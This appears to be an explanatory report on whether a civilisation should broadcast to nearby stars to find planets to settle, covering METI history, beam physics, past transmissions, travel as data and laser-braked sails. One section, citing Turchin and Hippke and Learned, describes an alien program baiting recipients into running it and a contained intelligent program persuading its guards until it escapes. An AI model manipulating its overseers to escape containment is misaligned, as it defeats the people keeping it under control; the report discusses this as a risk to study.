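# Should a civilisation broadcast to nearby stars in order to find and settle planets?

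## What broadcasting to nearby stars involves

Interstellar broadcasting means deliberately sending a powerful signal towards other stars in the hope that somebody there will notice it. Humans have done it more than a dozen times since 1974, mostly by radio and seldom for more than a few hours. The question is whether a civilisation that wants to settle planets of other stars should broadcast in earnest, on the chance that a reply will show where the habitable planets are or help settlers reach them. Supporters expect anyone who answers to know more about their neighbourhood than a distant telescope can show. Others would observe first, because telescopes can find promising planets without revealing who is looking. Some prefer to send probes, uncrewed craft that might copy themselves on arrival, because these could survey planets even if nobody there can reply. Still others think the civilisation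 should stay silent, because a listener may be dangerous and nobody can recall a signal.

A light-year is the distance light travels in a year, about 9.5 trillion kilometres, and radio waves travel at the same speed. SETI, the search for extraterrestrial intelligence, means listening and looking without transmitting. METI, messaging extraterrestrial intelligence, means transmitting, and some people call it active SETI. Passive observation means learning about other planetary systems by telescope alone, including by listening. Leakage is radio and other emission that escapes a planet as a by-product of ordinary activity. Space Daily's *Humanity never chose to announce Earth to the galaxy* (2026) gives the example of NASA's commands to spacecraft at Mars, which continue into space past Mars.

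People sent messages to the stars before the practice was called METI. Williams (2026) recounts in *A Brief-ish History of METI. Part I* that scientists used to pursue listening and sending together. The astronomer Frank Drake, for example, ran the first SETI experiment in 1960 and helped to make the first such message fourteen years later. The Russian radio engineer Alexander Zaitsev separated the two in *Messaging to Extra-Terrestrial Intelligence*. In his usage, active SETI means transmitting in order to make a search succeed, while METI has the larger aim of telling other civilisations that they are not alone. He also worried that no search can succeed if everyone listens and no one transmits, a problem now known as the SETI paradox. A would-be settler fits neither description very well, because it wants information about planets and contact is a means of getting it.

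### Why a beam reaches so far

A transmitter that radiates equally in all directions spreads its power over an ever larger sphere, so doubling the distance makes the signal four times weaker, as Bentley (2026) explains in *We may have accidentally sent the strangest messages to 29 alien worlds*. A dish antenna's signal weakens with distance at the same rate, but it is much stronger within the beam because the dish concentrates its power into a narrow cone. The antenna's gain is the factor by which it concentrates the power. Multiplying the gain by the transmitter's power gives the effective radiated power, which is the power an all-round transmitter would need to appear equally strong to a listener inside the beam.

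For a dish of diameter D and a wavelength λ, the gain is at most (πD/λ)². Take the planetary radar near Evpatoria in Crimea, for which Zaitsev gives a 70-metre dish, an average power of 150 kilowatts and a wavelength of 6 centimetres. Here πD/λ comes to about 3,700, so the gain is about 13 million and the effective radiated power about 2 trillion watts. (Real dishes waste some of this; 1 to 2 trillion is a fairer figure.)

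Since signal strength falls with the square of distance, range grows with the square root of gain. The ideal beam therefore reaches about 3,700 times as far as the same 150 kilowatts sent equally in all directions. If a receiver could just detect the beam from 70 light-years away, it would lose the signal sent in all directions at about one light-week from Earth, which is well outside the planets but less than a hundredth of the way to the nearest star.

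Concentrating a signal in a narrow beam limits its coverage. Evpatoria's beam is about a twentieth of a degree wide, a tenth of the apparent width of the Moon, and listeners outside it receive almost nothing. The sender therefore usually points at one star for a while, then moves on to the next.

Transmitter power alone is a poor guide to how far a signal can reach. The Goldstone radar in California has a dish as wide as Evpatoria's, but 3.2 times the power and a wavelength 1.7 times shorter, which together make its effective radiated power about nine times higher. Zaitsev's estimates of their data rates rise by a similar factor, from 60 bits per second for Evpatoria to 550 for Goldstone. The 2017 message to Luyten's Star was sent from a 32-metre dish near Tromsø in Norway with a peak power of 2 megawatts, according to Universe Today, about thirteen times Evpatoria's average. But that radar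 has a wavelength of about 32 centimetres, and its effective radiated power works out at roughly a tenth of Evpatoria's.

Those data rates also depend on a generous assumption about the listener. Zaitsev supposes a receiver 70 light-years away with an effective collecting area of one million square metres, more than any radio telescope on Earth has. A bare "we are here" takes much less power than a message with content, because the sender can put all the power into a single steady tone. But a settler who wants to ask a question that somebody can understand has to send content.

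A broadcast has to be aimed well, and it also has to arrive when the listener is looking. Zaitsev cites an estimate by the Soviet author Peter Makovetsky that good timing could raise the chance of contact by a factor of tens. Both sides would time their sending and listening by an event that each can see, such as the nova in Cygnus in August 1975.

Human broadcasts have given listeners little time to detect them. The 1974 message from the Arecibo radio telescope in Puerto Rico lasted three minutes. The three messages that Zaitsev and his colleagues sent from Evpatoria between 1999 and 2003 gave each target star between one and four hours. The four projects transmitted for about 37 hours in total.

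### Round-trip time and the messages so far

The round-trip time, the least time between sending a signal and receiving a reply, is two years for each light-year of distance, and no engineering can shorten it. A civilisation whose members live about as long as humans do can therefore usefully put questions only to the nearest stars, and senders have shifted towards closer targets. The Arecibo message went to the star cluster M13, from which no answer can reach Earth for some 48,000 years. Robert Lodder, who led the scientific team behind a 2023 message to the star TRAPPIST-1, said in Space.com's *1st 'interstellar tourism campaign' urges aliens to visit Lexington, Kentucky* that his team picked the star partly because an answer might come within somebody's lifetime.

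The table lists the main transmissions. The distances for 1974 and for 1999 to 2003 come from Zaitsev. For messages sent to several stars, the table gives the earliest possible reply date.

| Sent | Message and place | Target | Distance (light-years) | Earliest possible reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | Arecibo message, Puerto Rico | M13 star cluster | about 24,000 | about the year 50,000 |
| 1983 | Message to Altair, California | Altair | 16.7 | 2017 |
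| 1999 | Cosmic Call 1, Evpatoria | four stars | 51.8 to 70.5 | 2103 |
| 2001 | Teen Age Message, Evpatoria | six stars | 45.9 to 68.5 | 2093 |
| 2003 | Cosmic Call 2, Evpatoria | five stars | 32.8 to 45.9 | 2069 |
| 2008 | A Message From Earth, Evpatoria | Gliese 581 | 20.3 | 2049 |
| October 2017 | Sónar Calling GJ 273b, Tromsø | Luyten's Star | 12.36 | 2042 |
| October 2022 (planned) | Stihia festival message | TRAPPIST-1 | 39 | 2100, if it went out |
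| Late 2023 | Lexington tourism message, Kentucky | TRAPPIST-1 | about 40 | 2103 |

The 2022 entry is doubtful because its two sources describe a plan and neither confirms a transmission. Space War's *Blasting out Earth's location with the hope of reaching aliens* announced the broadcast for 4 October from the Goonhilly station in England, while the Stihia festival's *Deep space radio message* page gives Evpatoria as the starting point. Another group designed a 26-kilobyte message that year for a giant dish in China and an array in California, but Benningfield (2022) warned that it might never be sent. Its target region is also thousands of light-years away.

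The Lexington message went out by infrared laser, with the approval of the US Federal Aviation Administration. Lasers suit the job because light's wavelength is so short that even a small telescope has an enormous gain, calculated by the same formula as for a dish. This laser's power was modest. *Near-IR SETI and METI*, the senders' own account, places it between that of the 4-watt laser aboard NASA's Psyche spacecraft and that of the 5-kilowatt laser that signals to Psyche from the ground.

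In May 2025 the European Space Agency transmitted a performance of *The Blue Danube* from its antenna at Cebreros in Spain. According to ESA (2025), the signal passed the Voyager 1 spacecraft after 23 hours. It had no target star, so there is no date when a reply could be expected.

### The Great Silence, and why settlement comes into it

Nobody has confirmed a signal from another civilisation. A reply from Altair could have arrived by 2017, but astronomers have reported none. People in the field call this absence of signals the Great Silence. It has persisted despite serious searching. In *The First Decade of Breakthrough Listen*, Cowing (2026) calls the project the most comprehensive search ever for technosignatures, which are remotely detectable signs of technology.

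How much we can infer from the silence depends on what the searches could have detected. Astronomers had thought that one Breakthrough Listen survey covered about 288,000 catalogued stars. Researchers who modelled the galaxy on a computer now put the number inside the telescope beams at over 6.18 million, according to Space Daily's *A Breakthrough Listen survey was thought to have covered about 288,000 stars* (2026). Even so, the survey can rule out a transmitter only if it was close enough, strong enough and switched on for enough of the time. Humanity has transmitted far too rarely to meet the last condition, so a listener near one of the Cosmic Call stars who points a telescope at the Sun on the wrong day will detect nothing.

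Settlement is relevant because it should be easier to notice than a radio beam. In 1950 the physicist Enrico Fermi asked his lunch companions at Los Alamos, "Where is everybody?" According to Williams, they concluded that if interstellar travel were feasible and desirable, somebody should have visited Earth several times already.

*The Search for Technosignatures* (Vidal, Fields and colleagues, 2026) calculates how many times a craft could have crossed the galaxy since Earth formed. The Milky Way is about 100,000 light-years across, so a craft travelling at a tenth of the speed of light crosses it in a million years. Earth is 4.5 billion years old, which is long enough for 4,500 crossings. That figure is a poor guide to the number of visits, because a craft that crosses the galaxy in a straight line passes close to very few stars.

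Exploring the whole disc takes longer. Vidal and colleagues cite estimates of 50 million to one billion years, a small part of the galaxy's 13-billion-year age. Probes that mine each new system to build more probes would speed up exploration, since their number would multiply at every stop. The argument holds even if only one civilisation is expansionist, meaning that it spreads to new star systems whether or not anybody has contacted it. Most stars in the galaxy's habitable zone are older than the Sun.

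The physicists Michael Hart, in 1975, and Frank Tipler, in 1980, concluded that humans are alone. Carl Sagan and William Newman answered that "the absence of evidence is not evidence of absence". Vidal and colleagues also call Hart and Tipler's argument flawed, because people have barely begun to search systematically for probes or traces of a visit.

They are partly right. We have searched so little that we could have missed small, quiet probes, or settlers who stopped short of the Sun. We are much less likely to have missed a civilisation that settled every habitable planet within reach, since Earth is one of those and nobody else appears to be living on it. But such settlers could have come and gone more than about four million years ago without leaving anything we would recognise. Vidal and colleagues cite work on the Silurian hypothesis (the idea that an earlier technological civilisation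 may have existed on Earth) that found artefacts older than that would be unlikely to turn up.

The silence from nearby stars is ambiguous, because their planets may be empty or may have occupants who do not announce themselves. Before a civilisation sends a ship on a voyage of many decades to settle those planets, it needs to know which of them are habitable and whether anyone is already there, and one way to ask is to broadcast.

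No one is known to have sent a transmission asking about planets to settle. The Arecibo message marked the telescope's refurbishment. Williams (2026) writes in *A Brief-ish History of METI. Part IV* that the message to Altair celebrated the fifteenth anniversary of a Japanese comics magazine. Russian teenagers chose the content and targets of the Teen Age Message.

The 2017 transmissions marked the 25th anniversary of a Barcelona music festival, but they also had a scientific purpose. Douglas Vakoch, president of METI International, the non-profit that wrote the message's mathematical tutorial, told Space.com in *Phoning E.T.* that the message was a prototype for something people would probably need to do a hundred times or more. The repetition is meant to get a reply, but Vakoch did not present it as a way to find somewhere to live. The purpose of the Stihia project was to warn of climate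 disaster.

Lexington's message comes closest to the subject of interstellar travel, but in it the city's tourism bureau invited aliens to come to Kentucky and recommended the state's wide-open spaces for landing a spacecraft. Nobody has yet broadcast in order to settle a planet, so the evidence on broadcasting for that purpose consists of argument and modelling.

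## The case for broadcasting to find and reach habitable planets

Writers on star travel, SETI and the death of stars have each made parts of the case for broadcasting in order to settle planets, usually while arguing for something else. This section combines those parts and fills the gaps to give the best version of the argument.

1. A civilisation that lives at only one star can lose everything at once, so it has reason to settle others.
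2. Before it commits itself to a planet, it needs to know things about that planet that telescopes at home cannot show.
3. A resident who replies reveals a habitable planet by replying, and can describe that planet and its neighbours.
4. A cooperative resident can also build equipment that the newcomers lack, which makes arriving much cheaper or faster.
5. Such residents may live within reach and yet not be calling, so somebody has to call first.
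6. A call costs little next to a ship, and the expected gain is larger than the added danger.

So a civilisation that wants to settle should broadcast to nearby stars.

Scheffer (1994) makes the closest published argument to this one in *Machine Intelligence, the Cost of Interstellar Travel and Fermi Paradox*. He argued that if machine intelligence is possible, travellers can cross between stars as data, and sending data by radio is many orders of magnitude cheaper than moving matter. He concluded that this gives a young society a "huge incentive" to join an existing galactic civilisation. He also calculated that deliberate interstellar communication is quite cheap. But he offered joining as a substitute for physical colonisation, and he concluded that a galaxy probably has at most one advanced civilisation to join.

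Other authors have given reasons for leaving home, described the limits of telescopes and suggested that someone at the far end could help. The rest of the argument is a reconstruction. It holds that a reply would also serve as a survey of planets, that settlers should therefore broadcast before setting out, and that the gain outweighs the danger. Opponents of broadcasting disagree most sharply about the danger.

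### Reasons to leave, and what telescopes miss

A star like the Sun swells into a red giant once it has burned about a tenth of its hydrogen, and sterilises any planet in its original habitable zone, the band of orbits where a planet can have liquid water on its surface. Gertz (2020), in *There's No Place Like Home (in Our Own Solar System)*, accepts that this ought to be a prime motive for migrating, but he doesn't think anyone will do it. He considers moving even a small part of a biological population to another star virtually impossible, and thinks a civilisation with billions of years of warning has easier options, such as moving to its outer planets or gradually widening its own planet's orbit. Even a civilisation that had to leave would need to move only once in several billion years.

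In *Strategy for the Search for Communicative Benevolent Extraterrestrial Intelligence*, Borisenko (2026) imagines a civilisation that has searched, concluded that it is alone, and decided to found one settlement every 100,000 years as insurance against extinction. Stars drift, and he estimates a good chance that a suitable one will pass within 3.2 light-years in each such period. If the ship takes 10,000 rocket launches to assemble, that averages one launch per decade.

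He lists other benefits too. Cultures that cannot share a planet could separate, and each new world would add evidence about what destroys civilisations. Nearer neighbours would make interstellar communication easier, and fewer empty planets would remain nearby on which a hostile civilisation might evolve.

This is a decent reason to want settlements but a weaker reason to broadcast. Borisenko's insurance policy is for a civilisation that believes it has nobody to contact. A civilisation that plans to move once in 100,000 years would also lose little by waiting a few centuries for better telescopes.

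*Interstellar communication network. I. Overview and assumptions* (Hippke, 2019) describes the limits of telescopes. Very large ones could detect the glint of an ocean and tell forest from savannah, but seeing a metre-long organism at the distance of the stars would take a receiver the size of a Dyson sphere, a structure that encloses a star. No telescope can examine plate tectonics, which may matter for habitability, from here. Life in water or underground would probably also go unnoticed unless it had technology.

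Gertz's list of requirements for biological settlers is even longer. Settlers need suitable gravity, temperature, air, surface chemistry and day length, on an unoccupied planet that is not all ocean.

Hippke concludes that probes are the only way to explore such worlds, but a broadcaster could reply that somebody who lives there could describe them to us. The answers would fit in a book, and by Hippke's figures a link that carries one bit per second can transmit a book in about 90 days. Settlers would have to trust the description because, as Borisenko points out, nobody can physically check data received from another star. He thinks this would force any lasting network of civilisations to be strict about honesty. Even if he is right, that would not help a newcomer whose only correspondent was lying.

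### Travelling as information

A resident could help newcomers arrive by building a receiver that turns their signal back into travellers or machines. How hard this is depends on what the newcomers send.

Hippke puts the human genome at only 1.2 × 10^10 bits, two for each of its six billion base pairs. *Artificial Intelligence for Interstellar Travel* (2018) describes how a transmitted genome might become a person. A converter at the destination would print DNA from the incoming data, and the DNA would reprogramme stem cells stored there. Frozen embryos might age or suffer radiation damage on the way, but the data cannot. The civilisation could also transmit an up-to-date design for the converter and have machines at the destination build it.

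Adding other species would lengthen the message only a little. Gurzadyan, in *Kolmogorov Complexity, String Information, Panspermia and the Fermi Paradox*, measures an organism by the length of the shortest program that reproduces its genome, and estimates that length at under 10^11 bits for humans. About 99% of mouse genes resemble human ones, so once the receiver has one mammal's genome, the next takes far fewer bits. He imagines a single compressed string carrying life on Earth like a Noah's ark.

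Gertz has a good objection to settling planets by transmitting genomes. A DNA sequence does not include the membrane and machinery that a fertilised egg needs to work as a cell. The egg then needs a womb with the right chemistry, and the baby needs constant care from something very like a parent. If someone solved those problems, the genomes could be used to found a new population, but the senders would not have travelled there.

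Sending a person would require transmitting far more data. *Is Interstellar travel to an exoplanet Possible?* (2013) describes an atom-by-atom description of a body as a daunting task, and treats even a computer simulation of the brain as a large problem. Hippke estimates that the brain has 1.5 × 10^14 synapses at 4.7 bits each, or about 7 × 10^14 bits. The traveller would experience no travel time, because the copy would wake up at the destination. Nobody knows whether a copied mind would work or would be the same person.

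Suppose the payload is 10^15 bits, which is Hippke's brain estimate rounded up. Borisenko models a laser link in which each end has a telescope in space and the sender has N laser beamlines of 2 kilowatts each. His approximate data rate in bits per second, over L light-years, is

R ≈ 62,500 × N³ / L².

Distance is squared, as it is for a radio beam. N is cubed because, in his cost model, the cheapest design increases the mirror's area in proportion to the number of lasers. More lasers produce more light, a larger sending mirror concentrates it better, and a larger receiving mirror catches more of it, so each contributes a factor of N.

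With 16 beamlines, the telescopes are 20 metres across and the link has the data rates and transmission times below. The data rates are Borisenko's, and each transmission time is the amount of data divided by the rate.

| Distance (light-years) | Data rate | Human genome (1.2 × 10^10 bits) | Assumed mind (10^15 bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.2 | 25.6 megabits per second | 8 minutes | 1.2 years |
| 10 | 2.56 megabits per second | 1.3 hours | 12 years |
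| 32 | 256 kilobits per second | 13 hours | 124 years |
| 100 | 25.6 kilobits per second | 5.4 days | 1,240 years |

The 3.2-light-year row is optimistic because it assumes a rare close passage, and no star is currently that close to the Sun. Borisenko thinks the nearest inhabited planet is most likely about 32 light-years away, so 124 years is the more relevant figure. He calls his numbers coarse and preliminary.

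When the resident is 32 light-years away, the request takes 32 years to arrive and the answer takes 32 years to return. The settler then transmits for 124 years, and the last bit takes another 32 years to arrive. The total is 220 years even if the resident builds the receiver instantly. A ship travelling at a tenth of the speed of light would take 320 years.

The advantage grows with better equipment. If both sides used 40-metre telescopes and the sender had 64 beamlines, the rate would rise to about 16 megabits per second, the transmission would take less than two years, and the total would fall to 98. But the resident would have to pay for half of that improvement.

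Today's equipment is far too slow to transmit a mind. At the 60 bits per second that Zaitsev credited to the Evpatoria radar, sending one would take about half a million years. Hippke estimates that if a transmission would take more than about 100,000 years, it is better to store the data in a physical object and send that instead.

Most people who have written about travelling by radio don't rely on a resident to build the receiver. A post on the blog SelfAwarePatterns describes settlers sending one small, perhaps microscopic, machine to build a factory and then a receiving antenna, after which copies of minds follow by radio. Gurzadyan wants a network of self-copying automata in place first, and estimates that the network would take about 30 million years to fill the galaxy. Settlers who can do this are using probes and don't need to broadcast. A willing resident would save time, because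 a probe travelling at one per cent of the speed of light takes 3,200 years to cover 32 light-years, while a radio request for a receiver takes 32 years.

### Stopping a light sail

A resident could also help a craft that travels physically, by using a laser to push its light sail, a very thin mirror. Reflected light exerts a force of 2P/c, where P is the beam's power and c is the speed of light, so accelerating a 100-tonne ship at one Earth gravity takes about 1.5 × 10^14 watts. This is several times all the power humanity uses. *Xenology* (Freitas, 1979), an early textbook on extraterrestrial life, gives a similar figure of 10^14 watts. Sails of about a gram need far less power, which is why current plans favour them.

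A fast interstellar sail would be hard to stop at its destination. Heller and Hippke (2017), in *Deceleration of high-velocity interstellar photon sails into bound orbits at α Centauri*, note that a sail travelling at a fifth of the speed of light would reach Proxima Centauri, the nearest star, in about 20 years and then cross the system within hours. It could brake using the light of the target stars, but only if it arrived at no more than 4.6% of the speed of light. The trip to Alpha Centauri, Proxima's bright companions, would then take about 95 years, and reaching Proxima would take another 46. This assumes a sail as light as graphene, measuring 316 metres on a side and carrying a payload of 10 grams.

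Braking a probe with a laser at home is harder still. In 1984 the physicist Robert Forward proposed nested sails, one of which would reflect the laser back onto another to slow it down. The beam would have to stay focused all the way to the target, which *Direct Exoplanet Investigation using Interstellar Space Probes* (2017) says requires transmitting optics thousands of kilometres across. Because of diffraction, infrared light from a transmitter one kilometre wide spreads to roughly 40,000 kilometres across by the time it reaches the nearest star, and almost all of it misses the sail.

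A laser at the destination avoids the problem because it can fire at the sail from close by. Freitas describes this arrangement, in which the ship slows down "with the active assistance of the receiving civilization". With such help, a sail could reach Alpha Centauri in about 22 years instead of 95.

Freitas also describes how a ship could slow down with nobody at the destination to help. In a scheme he credits to Philip Norem, the ship extends long charged wires so that the galaxy's magnetic field bends its path into a huge arc. It then approaches the target from the far side, heading back towards home, so the home laser can slow it. This needs a laser array perhaps 250 kilometres wide and a correspondingly large sail.

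For the resident, a braking laser is an easier request to grant than a receiver, because it doesn't run anyone else's program and the resident can switch it off. But the resident would also want to be sure that the incoming ship wouldn't hit their planet. At a fifth of the speed of light, one gram carries as much energy as about 430 tonnes of TNT, and a 100-tonne ship carries as much as 43 billion tonnes.

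### Asking for refuge, asking permission, staking a claim

A settler's message should depend on its situation. The literature contains hints of at least three messages, but nobody has developed any of them into a plan for settling.

*Refuge.* Gertz thinks that civilisations around dying stars are among the likeliest to send beacons, because they are old, perhaps self-confident, and in distress. Klaes (2009), in *The Why of METI and SETI*, recalls a novel by James Gunn in which a people whose sun is about to explode transmit everything they know. Klaes finds the motive convincing because a doomed society has nothing left to fear from being noticed. This strengthens the case for refuge, since being noticed is the main risk of broadcasting. But Gunn's aliens ask for nothing in return. The idea that they would ask to be rebuilt is this report's extension of the argument, although one comment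 under Klaes's essay mentions aliens who send the code for recreating themselves.

A refuge also has to hold many people. Hippke estimates that all human brains together contain 10^25 bits, which would take more than a trillion years to send over the 20-metre link at 32 light-years. With 80-metre telescopes and 256 beamlines, sending one mind would take about 11 days, so only a thousand could be sent in 30 years. But all 10^25 bits would fit in about 100 grams of molecular storage. A civilisation should therefore send its whole population as stored data on a small ship and broadcast only to arrange for them to be received.

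A civilisation could broadcast to seek consent for settlement, asking which planets are free and whether anybody objects. Gertz offers the best reason for doing so, though he isn't arguing for broadcasting. He speculates that civilisations may share a metalaw, a set of rules binding on all of them, which might open barren worlds to settlers and close living ones. Alternatively, the whole law could be "don't come", enforced by destroying anybody who colonises even one other system. Borisenko likewise considers it a dangerous failure for a civilisation to decide wrongly that it is alone and expand carelessly. If such rules might exist, a settler would do well to learn them before launching a ship. It is less clear who could give consent, since somebody living ten light-years from a barren planet may have no better claim to it than the newcomer.

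The broadcaster could instead announce that a planet is taken, so that others keep away. Klaes imagines very advanced beings who tell us that they need our solar system for a construction project, and who can safely do so because we cannot harm them. A weaker claimant could help a rival reach the planet first. Suppose the claimant's ship needs 320 years to travel the 32 light-years to the planet. The claim reaches a rival 32 light-years away after 32 years. If that rival lives ten light-years from the planet and travels at the same speed, it can arrive a century later, 188 years before the claimant. Announcing a claim makes sense only if the claimant is strong enough to enforce it or everybody already respects such claims.

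### Only occupied planets reply

The most obvious weakness of this argument is that settlers want an uninhabited planet, but a broadcast can only find planets whose inhabitants reply.

Silence does not show that a planet is unoccupied. Its residents may not have been listening, may have chosen not to answer, or may have no radio. Earth has had life for billions of years, but nobody here could have replied until about a century ago.

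Silence after a broadcast is weak evidence that a planet has no technological residents. Let p be the chance that a planet has such residents, and r the chance that they would hear the call and answer it. If no reply comes, the chance that they exist falls to p(1 − r)/(1 − pr). If p is 1% and r is 10%, decades of waiting without a reply lower the chance only from 1% to 0.9%.

The civilisation has learned nothing about other life, which could endanger its colonists. Gertz points out that local microbes might infect or eat them. If the two kinds of life were too different to digest each other, the colonists could starve, because local organisms would already fill every niche where crops might grow.

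Supporters' first answer is that a broadcast helps settlers learn which worlds to avoid. A single reply rules out a planet whose residents object, before the settlers waste a ship that requires 10,000 launches. This is true, but it makes the broadcast a safety check on targets the settlers have found some other way, and it works only where the residents choose to answer.

A civilisation that broadcasts might learn of vacant planets from its neighbours. Borisenko's model supports this because it predicts a galaxy with many civilisations and many vacant planets. In the model, civilisations spread because stars drift apart. A settled star typically moves at about 50 kilometres per second relative to the star its settlers came from, so after a million years the two are some 160 light-years apart and the laser link between them has become too slow to be worth maintaining. Each civilisation therefore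 founds a new settlement now and then to keep a few neighbours within about 30 light-years. Over a billion years these settlements unintentionally fill the galaxy.

A civilisation stops settling planets when another colony would no longer pay for itself. Borisenko can say only that this happens when somewhere between 1% and 99% of habitable planets are settled, but he doubts that anyone would pay to raise the share from 50% to 90%. If he is right, a typical resident knows of vacant habitable planets nearby and doesn't need them.

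However, Borisenko also expects residents to leave some planets empty so that new intelligent species can evolve there and be studied, and the residents might refuse to give those planets away. His confidence that somebody lives within 100 light-years rests on the model alone. He concedes that even a thousand years of failed searching could not completely refute it, which makes it hard to test.

More awkwardly for the broadcaster, residents of settled planets in Borisenko's scenario would already be signalling to new civilisations. Each planet in the network keeps a large laser station for ordinary communication. Orbital motion interrupts this communication for a week or so at a time, and the station can then be pointed at stars that might have produced a new civilisation. It would send an infrared beacon at 1,030 nanometres for about 24 hours, followed by a message with instructions for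 answering. The beacon might return twice a year or once a decade, or as rarely as once a century if only 1% of habitable planets are settled and each station covers a hundred stars. Borisenko calculates that a telescope 24 centimetres across could detect the beacon from 50 light-years away, and estimates that the search would cost less than one dollar a year for each person on Earth.

This model gives the best reason to think neighbours know of empty planets, but a settler who believes it should look for the beacon and answer it rather than call first. Looking costs less than broadcasting and reveals nothing in the meantime. Calling first would save time only if beacons were very rare. With one beacon a century, the average wait is 50 years, while a reply from a star 32 light-years away would take at least 64 years.

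Another problem is that a reply proves only that the planet suits whoever sent it. Life on Earth builds its proteins from 22 of more than 500 known amino acids, and Gertz thinks it unlikely that another biology would use the same ones, or air that we could breathe. He accepts an estimate that one Sun-like star in nine has a small rocky planet in its habitable zone, which would put the nearest within 10 to 15 light-years. But he suspects that the nearest planet with everything biological colonists need may be impractically far away.

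Minds that travelled as data would care much less about air and amino acids, and would hardly need a habitable planet, since a computer and a power supply could sit on an asteroid. Biological settlers do need a habitable planet, but they gain least from a receiver. For minds sent as data, the broadcast is a search for somebody with a receiver, much as in Scheffer's version.

### Why would anyone build the machine?

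The sender wants any resident that hears and understands the broadcast to build a device of unknown purpose and load 10^15 bits of the sender's software into it.

Making the message understandable may be the easier part of the task. Turchin's *The Global Catastrophic Risks of Finding Extraterrestrial AI Message During SETI* explains how a message could teach a stranger to build a computer. The sender transmits simple pictures line by line, as early television did, and shows electronic components next to their symbols. Anyone with a radio telescope will recognise a transistor. The sender can then draw the circuit of a very simple computer, since a few dozen logic elements are enough to run any program, though slowly. The recipient can simulate that computer on its own faster hardware.

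Turchin describes all this as a method of attack. His hostile message has a beacon, a language lesson, a blueprint, a program, and bait to persuade the recipient to run the program. The bait might be a cure for disease, power over rivals, protection from an enemy, or access to a galactic network. An honest settler's request would have the same parts in the same order, since it too must offer something in return for help. Turchin expects dangerous messages to outnumber harmless ones, because a message that makes its victims retransmit it will spread. He advises recipients not to run alien programs, and to keep the signal's content and even its source secret.

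An honest settler also cannot prove its good faith by letting the recipient inspect its message. Hippke and Learned (2018), in *Interstellar communication. IX. Message decontamination is impossible*, argue that nobody can make a complex message safe with certainty. A recipient could check a picture or plain text on paper, but unpacking a compressed file takes a program that runs billions of instructions, which no one can follow by hand.

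They then imagine the most careful test they can, a sealed computer on the Moon with fusion bombs ready to destroy it. An intelligent program could talk to its guards, plead with them, and offer cures to a guard who may have a dying child. If the chance of escape each year is above zero and the experiment never ends, the program eventually gets out. A recipient unwilling to take any risk would have to destroy the message.

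This worry applies directly to travel as information, because a mind sent as data is an intelligent program from a stranger. The mind would also arrive wholly in the host's power, so the settler needs to trust the host at least as much as the host needs to trust the settler.

Hippke and Learned advise senders to transmit no code, only plain text, images, music and the like in simple formats. A civilisation that followed this advice could still ask where the habitable planets are, but it could not ask anyone to rebuild its travellers.

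Some recipients might go ahead anyway. Hippke and Learned themselves judge the risk to be very small and the possible benefit very large, and they strongly encourage people to read an incoming message. Turchin thinks that if many groups had the message, somebody would act on it, and that governments would race one another for fear of missing an advantage.

Humanity, the only recipient we can examine, currently has no rules for handling a risky message, according to *Pluribus and the Alien Trojan Horse* (Cooper, 2026). Michael Garrett, who is leading the revision of the main international declaration on SETI, told Cooper that concern about such messages is legitimate and suggested studying a download under quarantine. He also thought that an alien program might teach us a great deal.

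A settler might find a recipient willing to build the machine. But a recipient who builds an unknown machine out of greed, or in a race with its neighbours, is a poor host for people whose existence will depend on that machine. A careful recipient would be a better host but is much more likely to refuse.

A careful recipient may find a nearby sender slightly reassuring. The attack Turchin describes suits senders who are too far away to travel, and he considers it unlikely even from a star 1,600 light-years away, because that is too close. By that reasoning, a request from 30 light-years away is less suspect than one from another galaxy, because a hostile neighbour could travel to the recipient instead.

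The resident might also benefit. Hippke expects that civilisations could trade art, inventions and other information between stars. In Borisenko's model, residents value nearby partners for easy communication and common defence. They also value data from societies that developed independently, which a settler could offer.

The settler would naturally use these openings gradually, first sending questions in plain text and pictures, then exchanging knowledge, and asking for a receiver or a braking laser only after the two sides had dealt honestly with each other for a while. At 32 light-years, each exchange takes 64 years, so five would take 320 years. A ship travelling at a tenth of the speed of light could make the journey in the same time without asking first.

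## The case for observing first

A settler willing to spend 320 years exchanging messages could spend some of that time observing instead. Telescopes can answer many of the settler's first questions, and nobody on another planet can tell that they are being observed. The settler can still broadcast afterwards, with a better idea of whom to contact and what to ask.

The best-known critics of METI argue for observing before broadcasting, although they were writing about contact in general, not settlement. The astrophysicist and novelist David Brin sums up the programme as "Looking, listening, seeking" in *The Search For Extra-Terrestrial Intelligence*, a paper he prepared for a 2010 debate. He points out that the METI sceptics all want more money for passive searches. His main reason for patience is that knowledge is growing so fast that humanity would be much better placed to choose in another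 dozen years.

Michael Michaud, a former American diplomat, chaired the committee that drafted the field's rules for handling a detected signal. Brin quotes him as saying that advocates of active SETI "want their efforts to have consequences". Unlike observing with a telescope, broadcasting is meant to change what another civilisation does. In a joint letter that appeared in Centauri Dreams' *METI* (2017), Michaud, Brin and seven others called METI "an attempt to provoke a reaction" from a civilisation whose abilities and intentions nobody knows.

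John Gertz, who also signed that letter, argues in *Reviewing METI* (2016) that there is no hurry to transmit. The stars will still be there later, and a signal can't be recalled, so later generations would have to live with the result. He would listen for decades "if not centuries" first. According to Centauri Dreams' *Freelancing an Interstellar Message* (2016), opponents don't necessarily object to sending a message once people have discussed it properly.

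Cost is another argument for listening first. Billingham and Benford (2011), in *Costs and Difficulties of Large-Scale 'Messaging'*, estimate that a beacon with a range of 1,000 light-years would cost between 1.2 and 6.8 billion dollars, depending on whether it sends short pulses or transmits continuously. They calculate that for about 2 billion, the Square Kilometre Array (a giant radio telescope) could search the whole galaxy for other civilisations' beacons, with no wait for a reply. This comparison is slightly biased towards listening. A settler wants to reach stars within a few dozen light-years, which takes a much smaller beacon, and the array will find nothing if nobody else has built one.

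Gertz adds that a broadcaster needs to listen anyway. Anyone who sends a message to a star 29 light-years away must watch that star for years, starting 58 years later, with several telescopes spaced around the globe so that at least one can always see it. He calculates that four dedicated telescopes could handle about 80 messages a century and catch at most about 40 replies. No METI group had such a plan when he wrote. A civilisation that builds good receivers first therefore loses little, even if it later broadcasts.

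### What telescopes can establish

The table sets out what a settler needs to know about a rocky planet and how much of it each method can supply.

| Question | Present telescopes | Planned telescopes | Needs a visit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orbit and size | Yes, if the planet passes in front of its star | Orbits of nearby planets that don't | |
| Temperature | An estimate from the starlight it receives | A better estimate, once the air is known | Climate at the landing site |
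| Air | Evidence for a few planets of small red stars | Main gases on about 25 Earth-like planets | Whether it is safe to breathe |
| Water | No confirmed case on a rocky planet in a habitable zone | Water vapour | Depth and chemistry of any ocean |
| Life | Disputed hints | Oxygen, ozone, methane | Microbes, and life underground or in deep water |
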